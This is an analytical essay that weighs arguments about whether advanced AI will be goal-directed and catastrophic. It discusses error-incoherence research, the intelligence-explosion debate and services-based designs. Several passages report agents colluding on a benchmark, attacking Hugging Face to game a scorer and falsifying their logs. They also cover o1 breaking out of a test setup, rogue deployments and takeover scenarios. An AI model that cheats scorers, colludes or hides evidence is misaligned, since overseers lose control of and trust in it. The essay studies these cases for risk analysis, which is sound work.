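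These results are evidence against the view that a language model's answers are arbitrary, but only weak evidence that it has goals. A model that had learned what people generally approve of would also give coherent answers, because most people agree that two deaths are worse than one. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from the lack of a settled preference, and Thornley's argument against coherence theorems relies on the possibility that an agent lacks one. Most importantly, a model can state a preference without giving anything up. To show that a preference works as a goal, researchers would need evidence that the model acts on it when nobody has asked about it, preferably when doing so interferes with its task.

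### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If capable AI mostly fails by pursuing the wrong goal, we should expect its errors to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they are. For most tasks they collected at least 30 attempts at each question from the same model, and split the error into two parts:

**Error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

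The table shows how this works for an invented multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. Each attempt counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and error is the squared distance from the correct answer.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

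Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

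As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps.

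Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. If so, people who expect capable AI to become a coherent optimiser by default are overestimating g, at least if the cutoff for goal-directedness is high. One reason they give for expecting inconsistency is that only a tiny proportion of the ways a complicated system could behave over time amount to optimising one fixed objective.

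The third row of the table shows a problem with this conclusion. The model always makes the same mistake, yet 90% of its error counts as incoherent because the mistake is rare. An agent that did its job properly nine times in ten and sabotaged it in the same way the tenth time would get the same figure. Squared distance isn't the paper's main measure, but the paper reports similar patterns with it. Rarity can't explain all the results, because on easy questions the larger models' errors became both rarer and more consistent. Still, a high incoherence score doesn't rule out an occasional, coherent attempt at harm, and one attempt might be enough for a catastrophe.

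The choice of tasks also matters, because each had a clear target and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched what the developers intended. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, consistent error would outweigh inconsistent error as models become more capable. The earlier example of tampering with a programming test is this kind of error.

Incoherence may also be fixable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, so averaging 32 answers cut variance to about 1/32 of its original level. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly in every case except Sonnet 4. Averaging is often impractical for actions, such as sending an email. But an agent can check a plan several times before acting, and customers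 will pay for reliability, so developers have good reason to look for other ways to correct errors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. This is impossible for about a third of the programs, which the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

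OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove a successful break-in, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a code they had obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face might hold records of other runs that would show how to get around this check. OpenAI had never switched such a check on.

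The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found that they succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others, so a selfish desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. When the attack began, more than 90% of those that had already been using the message board for some hours quickly joined it. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they believed it would help the group's research on cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher suggested that this inclination came from training in which agents learned to collaborate. The agents may also have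 treated each other's requests as instructions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

These conclusions about motive are tentative. Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In addition, an agent's written reasoning is useful evidence about its motives but not proof.

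Similar cases have occurred on a smaller scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, and 25 of these involved both deception and knowingly going beyond the task. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. The list can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way, because nobody has counted the tasks that went normally.

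Genewein and colleagues expect more incidents of this type wherever groups of agents have a goal, an automatic evaluator and a lot of computing power. They describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a fault in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers, and eventually staged a boycott. So agents with the same opportunity to cheat can behave quite differently.

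### Persistence, unwanted means and lasting goals

An agent can persist at a task somebody gave it, use means that nobody wanted, or have lasting goals of its own. Reports of incidents often don't distinguish among the three, but the evidence for them differs greatly.

Persistence is now well established. The agents in the Hugging Face case kept working for days on tasks that many of them had correctly judged impossible. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the incoherence results, which would suggest that long efforts break down. Parts of this effort did break down. The agents' coordination sometimes turned into conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that METR studied. But hundreds of unreliable agents can keep a steady direction if they share results and correct each other, much as averaging reduces the variance of a single model. The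 agents in this case may not have been typical, however. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and most of the agents in the test never joined the message board.

There is also strong evidence that the agents used unwanted means. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and they knew that attacking another company was outside the task. Their goal is less clear. The user had asked for a particular kind of break-in, while the agents worked for a passing score. Reinforcement learning could easily produce this substitution, because it rewards the score. In that case, the agents already had an objective slightly different from the one in their instructions, though it still concerned the assigned task.

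An agent with a lasting goal might instead pursue the same outcome in unrelated tasks, protect that outcome after its task had ended, or sacrifice its score for it. The closest examples are the agents that ruined their own chances of success in order to help the group. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so this habit carried over from one run to another. A habit that training has built into a model could have much the same effect as a lasting goal, even if no copy of the model remembers anything.

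However, training in collaboration could explain both the sacrifices and the message boards more simply. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had yielded nothing useful about the scorer, as we would expect if the attack was only a means of learning about the scorer. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

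If instrumental convergence holds, an agent with a lasting goal might try to keep running without permission. In early 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected the robustness to increase substantially within months.

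The value of g therefore depends mostly on the cutoff for calling a system goal-directed. If it is enough that a system can plan persistently towards an assigned task, with some understanding of how the world will respond, today's leading agents come close or already qualify. The incentives favour more of them, and a g of 90% or higher seems reasonable unless governments intervene or AI development changes direction. If a system must also have lasting goals of its own, the measurements and incidents so far neither establish a high g nor rule one out. A forecaster who uses the Hugging Face case to justify a g of 90% should therefore estimate *a* for agents of that kind rather than for an optimiser with a permanent objective.

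The difference between the two cutoffs may shrink as tasks get longer. An agent that works on a website for an afternoon has little use for resources next year. But a company could give the same agent the job of increasing profits indefinitely, and the agent would then have a lasting objective without generating any goals of its own.

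## Models of intelligence that predict high risk

Some researchers expected goal-directed AI long before AI agents existed. They think intelligence is largely the ability to bring about outcomes, so a system intelligent enough to be decisive would pursue outcomes almost by definition. On this view, g, the probability that the decisive systems are goal-directed, is close to 1. This doesn't determine a, the probability of catastrophe if they are, which also depends on what goals the systems end up with and how quickly they become too powerful to correct.

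### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The best-known formal version is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which compares many informal definitions and concludes that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To turn this into mathematics, they imagine an agent exchanging signals with an environment. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is then:

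**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that takes 20 bits about 1 in a million.

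An agent scores highly on Legg and Hutter's measure by doing well in most simple environments and fairly well in many complicated ones. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward.

Planning ahead raises the score. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

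Legg and Hutter admit that something could be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. Their definition therefore includes achieving goals, and a system that scores very high on their measure is strongly goal-directed.

This doesn't show that capable AI will have goals. A question-answerer that never acts to gain reward would score badly in most environments, but it might still be able to design a pathogen. Calling it unintelligent wouldn't make it less capable or less likely to be decisive. The goals in the formula also come from outside the agent and change with the environment, so a high score shows that a system can pursue whatever goal it is given. That supports a high g only if the cutoff doesn't require the system to have lasting goals of its own.

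The weighting is also disputed. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours.

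AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned in the previous section, has the highest possible score but is a poor example of the danger. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI, so it can't represent itself as part of the world. The argument for instrumental convergence depends on the agent being able to do this. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to agents embedded in their environments.

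The measure also doesn't predict how fast capability will grow. Brute-force approximations of AIXI would need enormous increases in computing power for steady gains, so progress could be slow even under a definition that sets no ceiling on intelligence near the human level. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

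### How training on hard problems could produce goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a causal argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, and argue that developers will get steering whether or not they ask for it:

1. Developers train a system on hard problems and reinforce whatever solves them.
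2. Hard problems contain obstacles that nobody foresaw, so memorised routines aren't enough. Training strengthens more general habits, such as keeping track of the target and looking for another route when one is blocked.
3. These habits are useful for many targets, so they carry over to new problems.
4. A system with enough of them behaves as if it wants things, whatever is happening inside it.

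One of their examples is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server had failed to start. o1 found a way to start it through a badly configured part of the test system and had it print the secret. The agents in the Hugging Face case went much further a year after the book came out. Both cases fit the argument's prediction that persistence will generalise, although both systems were still working on an assigned task.

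The argument so far supports a high *g*. To support a high *a*, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that the outcomes AI pursues would be bad for us. The online *Resources for Chapter 4* of their book, which accompany the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", include the objection that training a system to be helpful should remove any unhelpful goals. They answer with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave us a taste for sweet food and sex instead of a desire for descendants. These drives served the purpose well enough until people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, training could give an AI drives that produce helpful behaviour only while its options resemble those it had in training.

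A system with such drives could be dangerous without hating anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Evolution is a single example, and it differs from AI training in ways that might reduce the risk. No one was inspecting human brains as they evolved or checking whether people had begun to like the wrong things, but developers can test a model and retrain it. How much this helps depends on whether they can distinguish a system that shares their goals from one that only behaves well during tests.

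In a written debate in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that solving hard problems was as closely tied to pursuing outcomes as Yudkowsky claimed. He thought AI might become much better than people at scientific research before it had strong long-term motivations of its own. He also thought a system might work out what somebody would do to achieve a goal without itself pursuing that goal. Ngo considered Yudkowsky too confident in applying abstractions such as consequentialism, which Ngo expected to be messier in real systems than in theory.

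Yudkowsky replied that most of the danger is in the search for a plan. Suppose we ask a system for a plan that will eliminate a disease within five years. If it searches well enough, it will find plans that overcome every obstacle, including regulators who might object. On this view, leaving the system unable to carry out its plan removes only a small part of the danger.

This reply seems to support a higher b more than a higher g. A planner that only answers questions could give us a plan with catastrophic consequences that we fail to notice before following it, even if the planner has no stake in the result. But people could still read the plan and reject it, and the planner wouldn't respond by trying something else.

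*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, gives Yudkowsky's stated probability as over 95%. The figure comes from an undated Wikipedia list, which the paper describes as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. The claim in the book's title is conditional on someone building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise describes loss of control as the default outcome of building it. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Someone could accept all of these conditional claims and still think catastrophe is unlikely because they expect governments to prevent anyone from building such a system.

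Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise this kind of argument as unfalsifiable, and they are partly right. A well-behaved AI system is consistent both with the view that AI will be safe and with the view that it will turn on us once it can. But the step from hard problems to persistence is testable, and the evidence so far mostly supports it. The high estimate of *a* depends on the further claim that persistent systems will acquire goals incompatible with human survival, which is much harder to test before it matters.

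### A learning system like the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the danger to come from an AI design that nobody has built yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says language models will never reach superintelligence and a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still undiscovered.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its cortex has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure, and he thinks it runs more or less a single learning algorithm. The design fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this same brain, which evolved on the African savannah, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a compact, general learning method that engineers could copy.

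Brain-like AI would have goals because of how it learns. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes sees only two ways an AI could find the rare sequences of actions that build a company or found a new science. One is imitating people. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability this way, so he expects comparatively little of this danger from them. The other is consequentialism, meaning that the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Brain-like AI would work the second way, with preferences that ultimately come from a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens.

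Knowing what people want wouldn't make the system want it too. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. We learn that he wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but this gives us a reason to queue only if we already like ice cream. Most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in with Ahmed or feel sorry for him. Byrnes thinks a reinforcement learner would lack these instincts unless somebody built them in, and nobody knows how to code them. A simple substitute could go badly wrong. If programmers penalise lying, for instance, the system may instead learn that getting caught lying is bad.

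Both g and *a* are therefore very high on this model, provided that Byrnes is right about where superhuman ability has to come from. In the discussion below the 2026 post, he defends that claim by imagining millions of AI systems sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. Byrnes thinks they would have to select ideas by their results, and that after enough centuries this selection would outweigh anything they had learned from human text.

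One commenter replied that people also choose ideas by their results without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. An AI that began by imitating people might keep something like those instincts as it learned. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the thought experiment makes it plausible that open-ended invention requires goals, but not that the goals must be callous. Byrnes also has to claim that the human influence would fade, and nobody has run anything close to the experiment.

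Recent developments have also made language models look more like Byrnes's future design. He wrote that imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues list results that seem to go beyond it, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch. They also report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. Byrnes had said that a large enough expansion of reinforcement learning should make us more worried about language models. On his model, they are probably less reassuring now than they were in 2025, though computing power is only a rough guide to where their abilities come from.

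Byrnes expects the later design to improve extremely fast. He guesses that going from a system clearly relevant to human-level AI to a superintelligent one would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. Training might need only one gaming graphics card. He compares this to AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that level took very little more.

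Byrnes discusses an objection associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps because somebody will already have found the earlier, less impressive versions. Byrnes concedes that such leaps are rare but offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also argues that slow progress would require a bottleneck that is hard to remove, and he can't think of one, which is fairly weak evidence about a design nobody has seen. The brain shows that a compact general learner is possible, but not that engineers who had built a mediocre version would need only 30 person-years to perfect it.

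In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an August 2025 interview, Shapira gives Byrnes's p(doom) as 90%. Byrnes's 2026 post defines the term as the probability of human extinction from AI if progress continues. A total that high is hard to reconcile with a moderate value of *a*. If g were 95% and b were 10%, for example, *a* would have to be about 94%. The same beliefs could give a much lower probability of extinction by 2030, because Byrnes thought in 2025 that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

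### A similar design with a risk near zero

Like Byrnes, Yann LeCun thinks that language models are not enough for human-level intelligence and expects a later design that plans. He described one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A world model predicts what would happen after each possible sequence of actions. A cost module scores the predicted results, and the system chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. The designers fix one part of the cost module, and another part learns to estimate future costs.

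LeCun calls this approach "objective-driven" AI. Such a system would be an optimiser, so anyone who expects the decisive systems to work this way should set *g* near 1. Yet the list that Amadori and colleagues cite gives LeCun's probability of extinction as 0%. For that estimate to be consistent with such a high *g*, *a* must be almost zero.

He thinks so for several reasons. He expects designers to build guardrails into the fixed part of the cost module, so that the system can't choose a plan that violates them, however useful the plan would be for the task. He thinks the human urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from our intelligence, and that machines won't have it unless we build it in. He also expects progress to be gradual, and has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did through years of refinement.

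Byrnes argues in a separate critique that this design leaves the central problem unsolved. A guardrail against harming people has to be code that recognises harm in situations its programmers never imagined, and the planner will search for plans that the code fails to recognise as harmful. LeCun's point about dominance doesn't answer this, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an urge to dominate. A system could seek control simply because control lowers its expected costs.

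The comparison with jet engines is better, but it depends on early failures being survivable. Engineers could study a failed engine and build a safer one. If guardrails fail first in weak systems, developers can probably improve them in the same way. Byrnes expects the planner to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less, which would leave hardly any weak systems to learn from. LeCun and Byrnes agree that AI will be an optimiser, but their estimates of catastrophe differ by about 90 percentage points because they disagree about whether people can specify safe objectives and how many attempts they will get.

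### The orthogonality thesis and two meanings of intelligence

LeCun's optimism and Yudkowsky's pessimism are both compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, because the thesis leaves open which goals are likely. But if the thesis is true, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent system to see for itself that harming us is wrong.

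The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for catastrophe can't combine this thesis with the prediction of superintelligence. They distinguish two notions of intelligence:

- *Instrumental intelligence* is skill at finding means to a given end. A system with only this kind could keep any goal, because it never asks whether the goal is worth having. This is roughly what Bostrom meant by intelligence when he stated the orthogonality thesis.
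- *General intelligence* is the broader ability that people have, which includes reflecting on their goals. Müller and Cannon think the prediction that AI will surpass us and escape our control relies on this notion.

A machine built to make paperclips that surpassed us in general intelligence could think about ethics at least as well as we can, and might decide that making paperclips is pointless. A machine with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't reconsider its goal, but then we lose the reason to expect it to surpass us in everything. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument for high risk is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through, and otherwise has at least one false premise. They accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

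The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year that one broad notion of intelligence is enough. An AI can think about a different goal without being moved to adopt it. A paperclip maximiser could understand every argument in moral philosophy and still keep its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had.

Häggström's reply is convincing as a defence of the orthogonality thesis, which only claims that such a system is possible. Real systems may still change their goals on reflection, as people sometimes do, and the timing problem described earlier suggests that this needn't be irrational. But for reflection to lower *a* by much, it would have to lead reliably towards goals that are good for us, and Müller and Cannon don't show that it would. A takeover might also require less than general intelligence in their sense. Carlsmith's APS systems, for example, have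 to plan and to understand power, but they don't obviously have to question their goals.

### How an intelligence explosion raises the risk

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Bostrom later expressed the speed of such a process as a ratio:

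**Rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Byrnes expects a fast rise because he thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody finds the right design, even if only human researchers are working on it. Most other forecasters who expect an explosion think improvement will get harder, but automated researchers will increase the effort faster than the difficulty grows.

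If AI capability, on some scale, doubles every 12 months, it is four times as high after two years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and capability is eight times as high after 21 months. Mathematically, it becomes infinite at 24 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that physical systems run into limits well before that, so growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips. They would also need reliable ways to tell whether a change was an improvement, or progress could stall. Nobody knows whether these limits would apply just above the human level or far beyond it.

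An explosion raises *a* partly by giving developers fewer chances to correct a mistake. Suppose the first powerful agents have a 50% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and each new generation of models gives developers an independent 40% chance of finding and fixing the problem before it is too late. If there is time for six generations, the problem has a 0.6⁶, or about 5%, chance of going unfixed, and *a* is about 2%. If an explosion leaves time for only one, that chance is 60%, and *a* is 30%.

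The numbers are invented, and assuming that the chances are independent makes slow progress look safer. If a misaligned system could hide its goals from the first test, it could probably hide them from the next five. The speed of progress therefore matters most to people who think testing works, while those who think a capable system would fool its testers can expect a high *a* even if progress is slow.

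An intelligence explosion would also magnify small leads. A developer three months ahead has a system about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival's if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that even a small lead in automated AI research could become insurmountable. If the leading system is misaligned, other AI systems may then be too weak to help contain it, which would remove one of the main safeguards that exist when many systems are roughly equal.

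If the leading system is obedient, the same advantage goes to whoever controls it. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine, and note that its adherents worry about many of the same capabilities as people who expect extinction. The adherents differ mainly in thinking that developers will solve alignment in time. Since *a* also covers misuse, such as founding a permanent dictatorship, an explosion can raise *a* even if alignment succeeds.

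None of this requires the AI to have goals. Researchers could speed up their work with a system that only answered questions, if they ran the experiments it suggested and used the results to train a better system. Such an explosion would raise b. It would probably be slower because people would remain part of every cycle, so a developer in a close race would have a strong reason to automate their part.

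## Models of intelligence that predict lower risk

LeCun gives one of the lowest estimates, although he expects advanced AI to be an optimiser. Other arguments for a low estimate are that advanced AI may not be an optimiser, or that intelligence may not give a machine much power over people. These arguments lower g, the probability that the decisive systems are goal-directed, or a, the probability of catastrophe if they are. They have much less effect on b, the probability of catastrophe if those systems have no goals, and some probably raise it.

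### Intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses translation to distinguish a system's knowledge from its goals. A translation program could have more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person and still only translate text. That knowledge would improve the translation, but the job ends with the last sentence, so the program would gain nothing by staying switched on or acquiring more computers.

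Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Some services would design, test and update others, so together they could learn to do almost any job people wanted. Drexler regards this capacity to develop new abilities as general intelligence, and he doesn't think any single program needs to have it. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any system rewriting itself.

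Drexler supports his more optimistic view with the orthogonality thesis, which pessimists often cite. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope that concern the distant future, and he thinks people can break nearly all practical work into tasks without such goals. Strong optimisation may even help if developers penalise computing time and side effects during training, because this also penalises any planning that the task doesn't require. Similarly, optimising a car for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers.

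Combining several AI services does not automatically produce one agent. Suppose one service proposes designs for a bridge and a rival service looks for faults in them. An engineer can consult either, and benefits from their disagreement. Even if each service maximises a utility function, no single utility function has to describe the pair.

The services could still collude against the engineer. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by using many systems with different training and information, giving them no memory between decisions, and adding critics, any one of which could expose a false answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had almost none of these protections, since nearly all were copies of one model and could read each other's messages. The incident is consistent with Drexler's account of when collusion happens, but counts against his expectation that developers would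 naturally choose designs that prevent it.

A more basic difficulty is that people can join services together. A company could connect services that forecast demand, write advertisements and negotiate with suppliers, then add a short program that keeps calling on them to raise profits. This program could run indefinitely, even though each service does a bounded task. Drexler concedes that services could make up an agent of any kind, that agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident, and that there is no clear boundary between safe services and dangerous agents. He gives the example of a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of increasing the money in certain accounts, which might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

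He even thinks that somebody will probably build general, self-modifying agents unless others prevent it. His optimism depends more on the order of events. If very capable services come first, people will have little to gain from such agents and will already have powerful tools for designing, monitoring and containing them. This would lower *a* as well as *g*. But the largest developers are already building agents, before superintelligent security services exist.

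Many of today's agents resemble services, since they finish a task, such as repairing a website, and then stop. The underlying language models fit less well, because a single one can translate, write code and give legal advice. Drexler's follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, keeps the framework and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Drexler's model gives a good reason to lower g if the cutoff requires lasting, open-ended goals, and a much weaker one if planning towards an assigned task is enough. It gives no reason to lower b. Drexler expects services to help people who intend harm, and to make products more addictive. He gives no probability of catastrophe.

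### Intelligence as imitation of people

In its first stage of training, a language model learns only to continue text, most of which people wrote. Some researchers therefore describe it as a simulator and compare it to the laws of physics, which govern a burglar and a police officer alike without favouring either. A language model can likewise write a villain's plan and then a detective's, but the goals belong to the characters and disappear when the scene ends. During this training the model never influences the text it receives, so it has no incentive to learn to control what users will type.

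If an AI is a simulator of characters, *g* depends on which characters people ask for and how long they keep those characters running. If the characters resemble ordinary people, *a* should be lower than it would be for a goal drawn at random. But a good simulator can also play a ruthless character, and somebody will probably ask it to.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, argued that agents built from language models are unusually safe. These "language agents" store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file, and a program repeatedly prompts a language model to choose actions based on them. In 2023, Park and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written biography, recorded what it saw, used the model to identify important memories, and wrote a plan for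 the day. One agent, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running for local office and spent it asking for votes, and by the end of the day the whole town was talking about his chances.

Such agents are goal-directed, so the argument leaves g high and tries to lower *a*. It addresses three problems with alignment:

- Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It turned the brick upside down. A language agent can simply be told to put red on blue, and it knows that flipping the brick doesn't count.
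- A system may learn to value the means to a goal. One that had to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless.
- Neural networks are hard to interpret, but anyone can read a language agent's plans, and a weaker AI system could check them automatically.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimates and assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which removes his first two premises. They then work through a large and a small reduction:

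| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

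One column divides the risk by about 200 and the other by about five, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how "very substantially" safer is interpreted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarize the reduction as roughly a factor of ten. All three reductions also assume that the written goals are the real ones, so if they aren't, all three are wrong.

The main threat to the argument is reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents might struggle with tasks that require practical skill or experiment, which would encourage companies to invest in reinforcement learning instead. Two years later, in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) observed that developers had begun to follow imitation with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They compare this to how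 AlphaZero learned board games, and warn that goals learned from imitation may drift.

The Hugging Face agents, which worked for a passing score, show what drift could look like. Anyone who had read only their written instructions would have been wrong about their goal. Still, their readability seems to have held up better than their obedience, since their messages and reasoning were in plain language and investigators learned a lot from them.

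Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it would be very difficult for a language model to hide a goal of its own, because nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent, and because any long-term plan would have to go into the readable memory. This was reasonable when a language agent was a general-purpose model with a program wrapped around it. Developers now train models to act as agents, so the models have plenty of opportunity to learn what their outputs do. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case also falsified their own records.

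Even an AI that imitated people perfectly might not be safe, since people are dangerous too. Salib and Goldstein point out that competition for scarce resources leads rational people into crime and war, and that AI systems with human-like goals would compete with us. Salib also argues, more reassuringly, that a rational AI might not want to build a more capable successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. If so, AI agents are less likely to start an intelligence explosion on their own initiative, though their developers could still order them to.

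### Whether AI is easy to control

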